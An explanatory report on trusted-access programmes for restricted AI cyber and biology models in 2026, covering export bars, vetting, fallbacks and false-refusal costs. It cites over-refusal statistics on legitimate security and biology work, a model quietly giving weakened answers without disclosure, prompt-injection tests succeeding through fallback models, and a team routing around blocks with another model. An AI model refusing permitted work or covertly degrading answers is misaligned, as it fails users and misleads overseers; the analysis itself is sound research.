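OpenAI's rules are easier to misread because Daybreak users may test other people's systems with permission, but the onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services", which are the firm's whole business. The firm would need to join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. According to Pipeline, approved members may use Blue or Red in client engagements, including penetration tests. OpenAI contacts interested firms if their work seems suitable, and gives no timetable. If OpenAI declined, the firm could still apply for Blue to protect its own network.

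The firm is a poor candidate for an invitation because it does not make software that millions of people use. If one of its testers maintained a popular open-source tool, that person could apply for Defense Access to secure the tool. That access would not extend to the firm's clients.

A cloud account would change only how the firm reached the models. The firm would still need Anthropic's approval for both its team and its client service. If it used Bedrock, it would probably have to open an account on Claude Platform on AWS.

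The White House has no known form that the firm could use to apply. The firm's account managers could put its name forward, but with 60 people and no widely used product, it may not be an obvious choice. A client that was already a trusted partner could not simply lend the firm its access, because OpenAI forbids sharing credentials and Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

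The two foreign employees would not disqualify the firm under either provider's published terms. Both would need background checks and company-controlled devices for Red Team Access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak everywhere, so the firm should confirm that the tester in Warsaw can use it. If a client's network holds export-controlled drawings, neither employee should work on that test until an export specialist has cleared it. The firm could give both employees a separate access role. If the government repeated its June order, the firm could then revoke their access quickly while the American testers kept working.

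### A checklist for applicants

The providers require the following, though some points apply only to certain tiers:

- An administrator submits the application from the account that will use the model.
- The organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying verifies their identity.
- The application describes the work accurately. With OpenAI, the organisation reports any material change.
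- A testing firm that wants Red Team Access provides the evidence on Anthropic's list.
- The organisation has the login, device and network controls for its tier before it applies.
- It tests only systems that it owns or has explicit permission to test.
- It gets separate approval before using the model for clients.
- It reports suspected misuse of its OpenAI credentials immediately.

The remaining steps are sensible preparation. None of them guarantees approval:

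- Put evidence on public web pages where possible, under exactly the same name as the application. Anthropic says this speeds up reviews.
- State in each client contract which systems the model may test and who can authorise risky steps, and keep records of what it does. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* recommends this for security service firms.
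- Tell clients that the provider may keep their data for 30 days and that its staff may read flagged conversations.
- Ask a lawyer and an insurer about the uncapped indemnity before signing OpenAI's addendum.
- Replace API keys with short-lived credentials now, even if the current tier still allows keys.
- Keep a second model or a manual method ready, because access can end without notice.
- Tell the AI companies' account managers if the organisation wants early access, since they may be able to put its name forward to the government.

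## What access do organisations outside the United States get?

Foreign organisations can buy most American AI models on the same general terms as American organisations, and several trusted access programmes accept them. But their access is less reliable. In 2026 the US government cut foreign users off from two models, and Anthropic twice supplied a Mythos model to American organisations while foreign partners waited. Britain's government testers also temporarily lost early access.

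### How an American decision reaches users abroad

Suppose a hospital in Lyon summarises patient records with software from a Belgian company, and the software runs on Claude Fable 5. The hospital has no contract with Anthropic. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 11:21 p.m. Lyon time on Friday 12 June. HSF Kramer says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, so the software would have lost access to the model before 1 a.m. Nobody was required to warn the hospital or tell it when the service would return. But the letter covered only two models, so the Belgian company could have switched to an older version of Claude if it had one ready.

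A government decision can also affect users without a legal order. If a bank in Frankfurt wants early access to a new cyber model, the developer may first have to show officials its list of proposed partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

Some limits come from the provider alone. In April, a laboratory in Seoul could not have joined the preview of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's biology model, because OpenAI offered it only to US companies. The laboratory could wait for OpenAI to widen the programme, and the bank could ask its account manager to nominate it. The hospital could do little except have a replacement ready.

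### What the June bar did to foreign staff

The June bar also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. An Indian engineer at its San Francisco office could have lost access to a model she had helped to build, while her American colleagues could still legally use it. Export rules normally treat green card holders like citizens, but the passage of the letter quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, makes no exception for them.

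Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, so its customers' foreign staff lost the same access as their American colleagues. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American firm with offices in Chicago and Toronto would have had to stop its Toronto staff and any foreign nationals in Chicago from using the models, even through the firm's internal tools. HSF Kramer warns multinational companies about this problem.

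If Anthropic builds a system that checks each user's nationality, a repeat of the June order could cut off only foreigners. American customers would keep their access, but the restriction might last longer because fewer Americans would press the government to lift it.

### Which foreign organisations got access

Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries ten days before the bar. Capacity reports that many of the new members maintain software that governments and other organisations around the world rely on, but it names no foreign members. The 11 outside organisations that Anthropic named in April are all headquartered in the United States. The country count also does not show how many members are foreign, because a group with only 15 foreign members could fit Anthropic's description.

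The companies' own announcements give a clearer picture of when foreign organisations could use particular models.

| Model or programme | Access for organisations abroad in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None from 12 June; returned worldwide on 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None from 12 June; foreign Glasswing members were still waiting on 30 June, after some US organisations had regained access |
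| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None at launch in September |
| GPT-Rosalind | None in April; eligible organisations worldwide from 11 September |
| Google's Fairwind Program | Partners worldwide from its launch on 2 September |

Organisations outside the United States waited longest for GPT-Rosalind, at about five months in the table, and OpenAI set that restriction itself. It made the model available worldwide in the same month that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. This difference fits the government's focus on cyber capability. Google's programme was international from the start but initially offered a smaller model.

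Anthropic said in September that it was working with the US government to give Mythos 5.1 to more "domestic and international partners". By November, organisations could apply for the next version through its verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A foreign applicant should first confirm that its country is eligible. It should also expect questions about its own government, because Anthropic may refuse an organisation that a government could force to hand over its access. The US government helps review applications for the highest cyber tier, so a foreign electricity grid operator seeking that tier would need a favourable review from American officials as well as Anthropic.

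Less is public about deals between AI companies and foreign governments. In May, the European Union said it was in contact with Anthropic about getting the region's banks tested for security flaws, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026). That statement does not show that any bank received the model. The best-documented arrangement is with Britain, whose government tests models but does not choose which British companies may use them.

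### The UK AI Security Institute's place in the queue

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test what advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. Leading developers have let it test models before release, but no law requires them to. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

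A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that ONCD, the White House cyber office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the account to Bloomberg the next day. Both officials spoke anonymously.

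Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations", which excluded the institute without naming it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have the model.

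The senior US official told Politico that American review came first "because they're American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But the British had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release. If the policy applied to those models too, the US government must have either finished its review early enough for the British to test them before release or let both reviews happen at once.

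On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Reuters' account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. The evidence for the reversal is therefore a press report, as it was for the original request. The reversal also gives the institute no right to a model, so each developer can still decide whether to provide one, and the White House could make the same request again.

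### American security and shared defence

The US government has a plausible reason to want access first. A model that finds software flaws can find them in American government systems, and officials told Politico that they wanted to secure those systems before partners received the model. HSF Kramer cites a June Reuters story, based on AP reporting, that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified US systems. Each additional organisation with early access increases the risk that someone will steal credentials or leak what the model found. A short head start would give the government time to fix the worst problems.

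Some foreign users are also hostile. Anthropic, cited by RUSI, reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. This is a good reason to vet customers, but a weaker reason to make British government testers wait. It also does not justify a ban on every foreign national, which applies equally to a hospital in Lyon and a Chinese intelligence officer, and which the officer might evade with a stolen American account.

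Allies can reply that their networks are connected to American ones. If attackers break into the Frankfurt bank, they may be able to send fraudulent payment instructions to its partners in New York. The banks also run much of the same software, so an unpatched flaw in one is likely to exist in the others.

Foreign organisations get some protection without using the models themselves. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, according to Capacity. Once maintainers fix a real flaw, users in any country can install the update. But the Frankfurt bank also has payment software written by its own staff, which scans of public code don't cover. For a similar scan of that software, the bank would need access to a capable model, or a supplier with such access.

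According to Capacity, Anthropic has acknowledged that people cannot check and fix flaws as fast as Mythos finds them. If more foreign defenders had access, they could share that work, but they would also send more reports to the same maintainers.

The argument for cooperation is stronger for testing. In 2025, CAISI and the British institute looked for security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Both companies described concrete improvements from the work, according to NIST (2025), and American customers benefited from them too. If the British institute can't test a model until just before launch, the developer has less time to fix what it finds.

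The American case therefore supports a brief delay in foreign access while the US government patches its own systems, but it is much weaker for an open-ended delay, especially for an ally that has already helped make American models safer.

### Negotiation and regulation in Europe

Soon after the June directive barred access, European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian, France. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The Commerce Department and Anthropic then settled the matter between themselves.

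The EU's AI Act gives its AI Office the legal power, which Britain lacks, to request information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts to help. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American system, where the threshold for which models the government wants to see is classified. Developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also their regulator. Under the EU's code of practice, AI developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code does not define the phrase.

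These powers would not have helped the Lyon hospital in June. The AI Office can check whether a model is safe, but it can't make an American company sell that model in Europe. The Act applies to models that developers place on the European market, so the office would also have a weak basis for demanding a model that only American organisations can use.

In October, when the US dropped its objection to early testing, the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security measures and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). An international agreement could give allied testers more dependable early access, but the United States would have to accept it.

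### Domestic models and open weights

Other governments have responded by trying to depend less on American companies. The European Commission has proposed a "technological sovereignty" package that includes support for open-source AI tools and a law to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

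Neither plan offers a quick replacement for Mythos. Data centres take years to build, and a British model trained on American chips would still depend on US export policy. RUSI doubts that such efforts can achieve full independence but expects the June cut-off to increase support for them.

American companies can try to reassure foreign customers instead. After President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Anthropic negotiated in June, and its models returned within weeks. A promise to sue might discourage an order, but customers would still lose the service during the case unless a judge acted within hours.

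Open-weight models offer more immediate protection, because a provider cannot switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computers. Singapore, a close security partner of the United States, is building its national AI programme on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Southeast Asia also has its own family of models, SEA-LION, and the Indian company Sarvam develops models for South Asia. Chile's president announced a Latin American model, Latam-GPT, in February. RUSI argues that American restrictions could push more countries towards Chinese models, which Huawei is already marketing to customers in Africa and Latin America.

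If a foreign bank moves to Qwen, US officials and AI companies can no longer vet the bank, monitor its use or withdraw its access, which could weaken the American security case for restricting access. The bank has to run and secure the model itself, and it depends on a Chinese developer for new versions. It may also be less able to find serious flaws, although the gap between open and closed models has narrowed.

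Organisations have options short of a complete switch. HSF Kramer advises companies to review their suppliers' contracts and plan for the sudden loss of an important model. The Lyon hospital could ask its Belgian supplier which model the software uses, whether a second one works and how long the change would take. For the bank, better login security and staff who recognise phishing may matter more than early access to any model, and these measures need no US government approval. RUSI warns that attention on frontier AI can distract organisations from such basic defences.

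## What does it cost to stay on a general or consumer tier?

Most organisations lose very little by staying on the general tier, because they seldom ask about the subjects that providers restrict. The restrictions mainly affect teams that write exploits, analyse malware or study viruses. These teams get weaker answers in their own field, and the safeguards block some of their harmless requests. They may get new models later than trusted partners, and a model they depend on can disappear without warning.

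Earlier access is worth most to organisations that write their own software. Project Glasswing's members could use a Mythos model to look for flaws for nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone.

Trusted status gives little protection against suddenly losing access. When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic's vetted partners lost access along with the public, and the first of them got it back only about five days before the public did.

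### Limits that vetting does not remove

Some limits come from the plan a customer buys. At launch, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge usage credits after that. Customers who paid by usage, through the API or an Enterprise contract, did not have this cut-off. Fable 5.2 is now available on every paid plan, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A subscriber who hits a usage cap has to buy more usage, and passing an identity check would not raise the cap.

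Data terms are a separate problem. Anthropic's 30-day retention also applies to Fable, unless an eligible customer arranges an exemption. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because it did not want to hand over its private questions on those terms. A company whose staff use personal subscriptions has no company contract through which to negotiate an exemption, and no administrator who can close an account when someone leaves.

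| Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to write an exploit | No vetting | Verification for that kind of work |
| A subscriber runs out of usage | Consumer plan | Credits or an API account |
| Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days | Standard terms for Fable | A zero-retention agreement, for eligible customers |
| A manager cannot close a former employee's account | Staff use personal accounts | A business plan with central administration |
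| A flagged API request gets no answer | A setting in the customer's software | Anthropic's fallback option |

In the case described in the last row, a business customer can be worse off than a consumer. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model automatically answers a flagged question. Through the API, the customer gets a refusal unless its developers have set up this fallback.

### Why the 5% average misleads

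The launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions passed to the older Opus 4.8, is an average across all customers. Suppose 100 customers have 100 sessions each, and the safeguards intervene in every session for four security or virology teams and in none for the other 96 customers. The average is then 4%, although each customer's own rate is either 0% or 100%.

Independent testers found much higher rates when they gave Fable 5 harder or more specialised work, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports.

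| Work | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| All sessions, measured by Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's set of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

*Claude Fable 5*, a commentary by the security firm CovertSwarm, says that for anyone running security work, "that 5% is the job." A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that ordinary defensive terms such as "CVEs" and "impact analysis" often triggered the fallback in testing.

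Users lose less when a blocked question falls back to a weaker model than when it is refused, provided the weaker model can answer it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% in Vals AI's testing when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When Vals AI counted those questions as failures, the score fell to 56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. So a student revising chemistry in Anthropic's app would have lost little with the fallback.

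The results for long tasks were less reassuring. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which could explain part of the difference.

Users could not always tell which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch between models in a separate log entry, not in the answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give weakened answers to questions about building advanced AI, without disclosing this. Developers objected, and Anthropic soon replaced the weakened answers with refusals or fallbacks that users could see.

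### How the safeguards work in Fable 5.2

In most of Anthropic's apps, Fable 5.2 passes flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic has upgraded Fable twice since June but hasn't changed the cybersecurity fallback. Users whose cybersecurity questions are flagged therefore get a model that is further behind Fable than it was in the summer.

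Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which were released in September, describes a small detector, called a probe, that monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe detects signs of cybersecurity work, it passes the conversation to a second AI model, which helps determine whether to block it.

Since version 5.1, the rules have let every user look for flaws in source code. They block the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often have only the compiled version. They also still block exploit writing and penetration testing. A company can therefore do much of the work of checking its own code without special access, but a malware analyst usually needs that access.

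The safeguards also have a deliberate safety margin, so they block some requests that Anthropic considers harmless. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) says Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, but according to the system card, its safeguards still triggered more often than Opus 5's. An unverified defender might therefore get fewer interruptions by choosing an Opus model from the start.

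The fallback can also make users less safe. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for an AI model in a file or web page that the model will read. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against such attacks with its safeguards on. As paddo reports, one strong automated attacker failed in all 2,826 attempts that Fable 5.1 handled itself, and every successful attack came through a fallback model. The tests resembled cyberattacks, so they triggered far more fallbacks than ordinary use would, but a defender examining real attack files may also trigger many.

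### How large is the capability gap?

The gap between general and trusted access is small for most scientific and engineering tasks and for finding software flaws, but large for turning a flaw into a working attack.

| Test | Restricted model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: technical tasks in several fields | Mythos 5.1: 60.9% | Fable 5.1: 55.8% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1: research tasks | Mythos 5.2: 75.3% | Fable 5.2: 74.6% |
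| OSS-Fuzz: trials that found at least a crash | Mythos 5.1: 78.7% | Opus 5: 79.4% |
| Firefox 147: working exploits | Mythos 5.1: 98.0% | Opus 5: 52.4% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards an exploit | Mythos 5: 78% | Opus 4.8: 40% |

The Terminal-Bench 4.0 comparison shows safeguards interfering with unrelated work. Its 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs. Anthropic attributes the difference between the two scores to tasks where an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened. Chance could account for part of the gap, which equals only three or four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the standard error of the difference is nearly three points if the errors are independent. Paddo calls the gap real on the basis of the two-point errors in the individual scores.

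Anthropic did not publish separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.1 because the safeguards triggered throughout the tests and left its performance "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8. The best direct measure of what users lose on a general or consumer tier is therefore a comparison of a Mythos model with Opus 4.8, such as the ExploitBench scores that The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported in June. The OSS-Fuzz and Firefox rows use the newer Opus 5, which is not the cybersecurity fallback.

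Anthropic's cybersecurity and protein design results for version 5.2 likewise list Mythos but not Fable. In one test, where models try to rediscover known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81.3%. Neither score measures the performance an ordinary Fable customer gets.

### False refusals in security work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied the largest body of real defensive requests: 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, 12.2% of requests received a refusal or an evasive answer.

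The rate depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's settings | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.7 times as often as the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authority or defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded refused requests to remove such claims, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of that fall may come from asking a second time. Even so, the finding supports checking users' authority outside the conversation.

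The three models date from 2024, so their percentages should not be applied to Fable 5.2, whose refusals also arise differently. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 refused only 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the consumer app, in a test that left out the safeguard classifiers. The low rate suggests that most of the refusals that hinder a security team come from those classifiers rather than from the model itself.

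Better rules could reduce false refusals without requiring users to be vetted. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content. A provider would weigh how much an answer could contribute to an attack, and the damage that could follow, against how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users need it. The provider would also consider the task's technical difficulty. This would help with routine work, but not with requests whose danger depends on who is asking.

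### False refusals in biology

In biology, the choice of provider can matter more than the question. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests in May, before Fable 5 existed. The requests came in groups of three that described the same kind of task with different targets. For example, one group asked for a protein that attaches to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin.

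Some models refused fewer than 1% of the requests, while one refused about 95%. A third of the requests involved toxins or especially dangerous organisms, so not all of the refusals were mistakes. xAI's Grok 4.20 best distinguished the groups, with a refusal rate about 79 percentage points higher for the riskiest targets than for the ordinary human proteins. Anthropic's models were far more likely to refuse than other companies' models. Nearly all of their refusals cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues read as a sign of standard refusals rather than case-by-case reasoning.

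Refusals are especially disruptive when an AI model runs several scientific tools in sequence. A chemist in a chat window can rephrase a question, but a refusal halfway through an automated protein-design job stops the remaining steps. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every task of this kind.

Many of these refusals depend on wording. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them and found significant refusal rates for routine tasks. The systems could refuse a harmless request that contained an alarming word, but they missed a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. A laboratory can therefore lose time to refusals that don't improve safety.

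But most of the 52 models in *BioTIER* answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, so refusals are not a general problem for biologists. A cell biologist studying human proteins may never need special access, or may only need to try another provider. Virologists who want to use Fable are worse off, because its safeguards target their field.

### An organisation that could not get help

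The public evidence from organisations without suitable access is mostly individual accounts. The best documented comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes a July 2026 cyberattack on the company as fully autonomous.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's responders wanted AI models to analyse logs containing the attacker's commands and code. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. With AI help, the team did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

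The blocks delayed the investigation but did not stop it. Hugging Face could recover because its staff knew how to run a large model and had the computers to do it. A hospital with two security staff might have had to read the logs by hand. Applying for trusted access during an attack would be too slow, since even Anthropic's quickest review has a two-day target.

### A cost estimate

An organisation can estimate the monthly cost of false refusals by multiplying four numbers: requests per month, the share wrongly blocked, the hours lost per block and the hourly cost of staff. Suppose a security team makes 1,000 cybersecurity requests a month, safeguards wrongly block 10% of them, each block wastes 15 minutes, and an hour of staff time costs $100. The team would lose 25 hours a month, worth $2,500.

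All these inputs are invented, so it helps to vary them one at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Monthly cost across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per month | 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 | $1,250 to $5,000 |
| Share wrongly blocked | 10% | 1% to 40% | $250 to $10,000 |
| Time lost per block | 15 minutes | 3 minutes to 1 hour | $500 to $10,000 |
| Hourly staff cost | $100 | $70 to $150 | $1,750 to $3,750 |

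The share blocked matters most in this example because it varies 40-fold, a plausible range given the differences between tasks in the student competition. The time lost per block matters second most, since it may be three minutes if the fallback model gives a good answer or an hour if someone has to do the work by hand. A team can measure both by keeping a log for two weeks.

Suppose applying takes 20 hours of staff time, or $2,000, and meeting the programme's conditions takes another three hours a month, or $300. If approval removes 80% of the wrongful blocks, the team saves $2,000 a month, or $1,700 after the cost of meeting the conditions. It therefore recovers the cost of applying in about five weeks.

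A web design company with the same number of requests might lose only three minutes on each of ten blocks, or $50 a month. Approval would save $40 of that but cost $300 in upkeep. At 15 minutes per block, a team needs more than 15 blocks a month for the savings to exceed the upkeep. A freelancer applying for the lowest tier has much less paperwork and would break even sooner.

Approval must also cover the work that the safeguards block. In OpenAI's test of advanced attack work, for example, Daybreak Blue unlocked only about one in 200 of the blocked requests. If the security team's blocked work resembled those requests, Blue would save the team about $13 a month, so applying would be worthwhile only if the team could get Red.

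The estimate leaves out rare emergencies. A hospital might have only two requests blocked a year, but if both come during a ransomware attack, the losses could far exceed the cost of applying. The estimate also leaves out flaws that a weaker model misses, and legal risks such as the indemnity in OpenAI's contract.

### Substitutes for trusted access

The easiest substitute for a company that wants to find flaws in its own code is a product such as Claude Security, which runs on Mythos. However, the OSS-Fuzz results suggest that Mythos 5.1 is no better than Opus 5 at finding flaws in that setting, and ordinary Fable users can now search source code too. The product may save a team a lot of work, but it does not let customers use Mythos to write exploits, the skill at which it is furthest ahead.

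Outside specialists can supply that skill. If a company needs to prove twice a year that its flaws are exploitable, hiring a testing firm with approved access probably makes more sense than qualifying for access itself. Hiring a firm works less well for daily tasks, or in an emergency if the company has no existing contract. Biologists have fewer such options, because OpenAI limits its Rosalind models to an approved organisation's internal use.

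Open-weight models give organisations the most independence. After the Hugging Face attack, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised security teams to test commercial models on real malicious files before they need them, and to keep an open-weight model on their own machines. But an organisation that does this has to maintain the open-weight model itself and may get weaker results on the hardest tasks.

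Open weights do not guarantee fewer refusals. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, refused about 95% of the requests in RefusalBench. At the other extreme, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B refused almost nothing, even when Weidener and colleagues sent 15 requests that any well-designed model should reject. A laboratory that adopts a model that refuses so little has to provide its own checks on how staff use it.

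Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so American organisations that use them face a political risk. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of these models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

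This recommendation did not change the law. But the organisations it would affect, such as power companies and defence suppliers, are among those with the most reason to keep a backup for security emergencies. A water utility that built its incident response around GLM-5.2 might have to replace the model at short notice. It could reduce that risk by also testing an American open-weight model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and by designing its tools so that they don't have to be rebuilt when staff change models.

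## Does gating keep dangerous capability from attackers?

Providers justify restricted release mainly as a head start. Defenders get a powerful model first, find the flaws in their software and fix them before attackers have equally good tools. This works only if three things are true:

- Defenders use the extra time to fix flaws.
- Attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere in the meantime.
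- The gate keeps attackers away from the restricted model itself.

Defenders have found a very large number of flaws, but open-source projects have fixed few of those reported to them. Defenders' head start over attackers has lasted roughly five months. There is little public evidence on how often attackers get past the access controls.

### What the partners found

Anthropic said the first 50 or so partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June 2026. In October it gave a larger count that covered every severity. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software had added another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these had been rated high or critical by then.

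The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, so Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, because the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer. The survey counted flaws that partners had verified, whether or not they had fixed them.

Outsiders can check only the open-source part of the work, for which Anthropic publishes its own running totals. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that these totals omit any flaw that a company such as Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own software and quietly fixes. The best evidence that companies have been repairing their own products is indirect. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, though some of those patches must have come from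 other tools and ordinary security work.

### Why repair fell behind

After a model reports a flaw, someone has to check that it is real, tell the software's maintainers, write and test a fix, and get users to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than these later steps. Anthropic's open-source figures show how much the gap has grown. The earlier column combines a count from 26 August with one that the security company VulnCheck published on 8 September.

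| Open-source flaws | Late summer | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the model | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Candidates checked by reviewers | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

These figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Reviewers reviewed about 20 candidates a day over those ten weeks. At that pace, they would need more than four years to clear the remaining 31,590, even if the model found nothing new.

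Fixes came even more slowly. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 (6%) of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. By November, the ledger listed 5,087 disclosed flaws and 217 fixes (4%). Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this record "a staggering failure". The record is probably better than the ledger suggests, because Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Software makers usually publish such an entry when a fix is ready, but even 442 fixes would be less than 9% of the flaws disclosed.

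Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the checked candidates were real, and the table gives some support for this. Between the two dates, the number of confirmed flaws rose by 1,433 while the number checked rose by only 1,368, so Anthropic must have revised some earlier verdicts or changed how it counts.

Anthropic responded to the backlog by passing more of the checking to maintainers. In October it launched a scanner that open-source projects can run themselves, and it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and analysed 34. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. The other nine were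 still pending. One project is not enough to establish the error rate across all projects, and curl may have few serious flaws left because experts have searched its code for years. Even so, false reports take up volunteers' time, because someone has to read each one before rejecting it.

AI can also write the fixes, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos for this. But The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so a person still has to review them.

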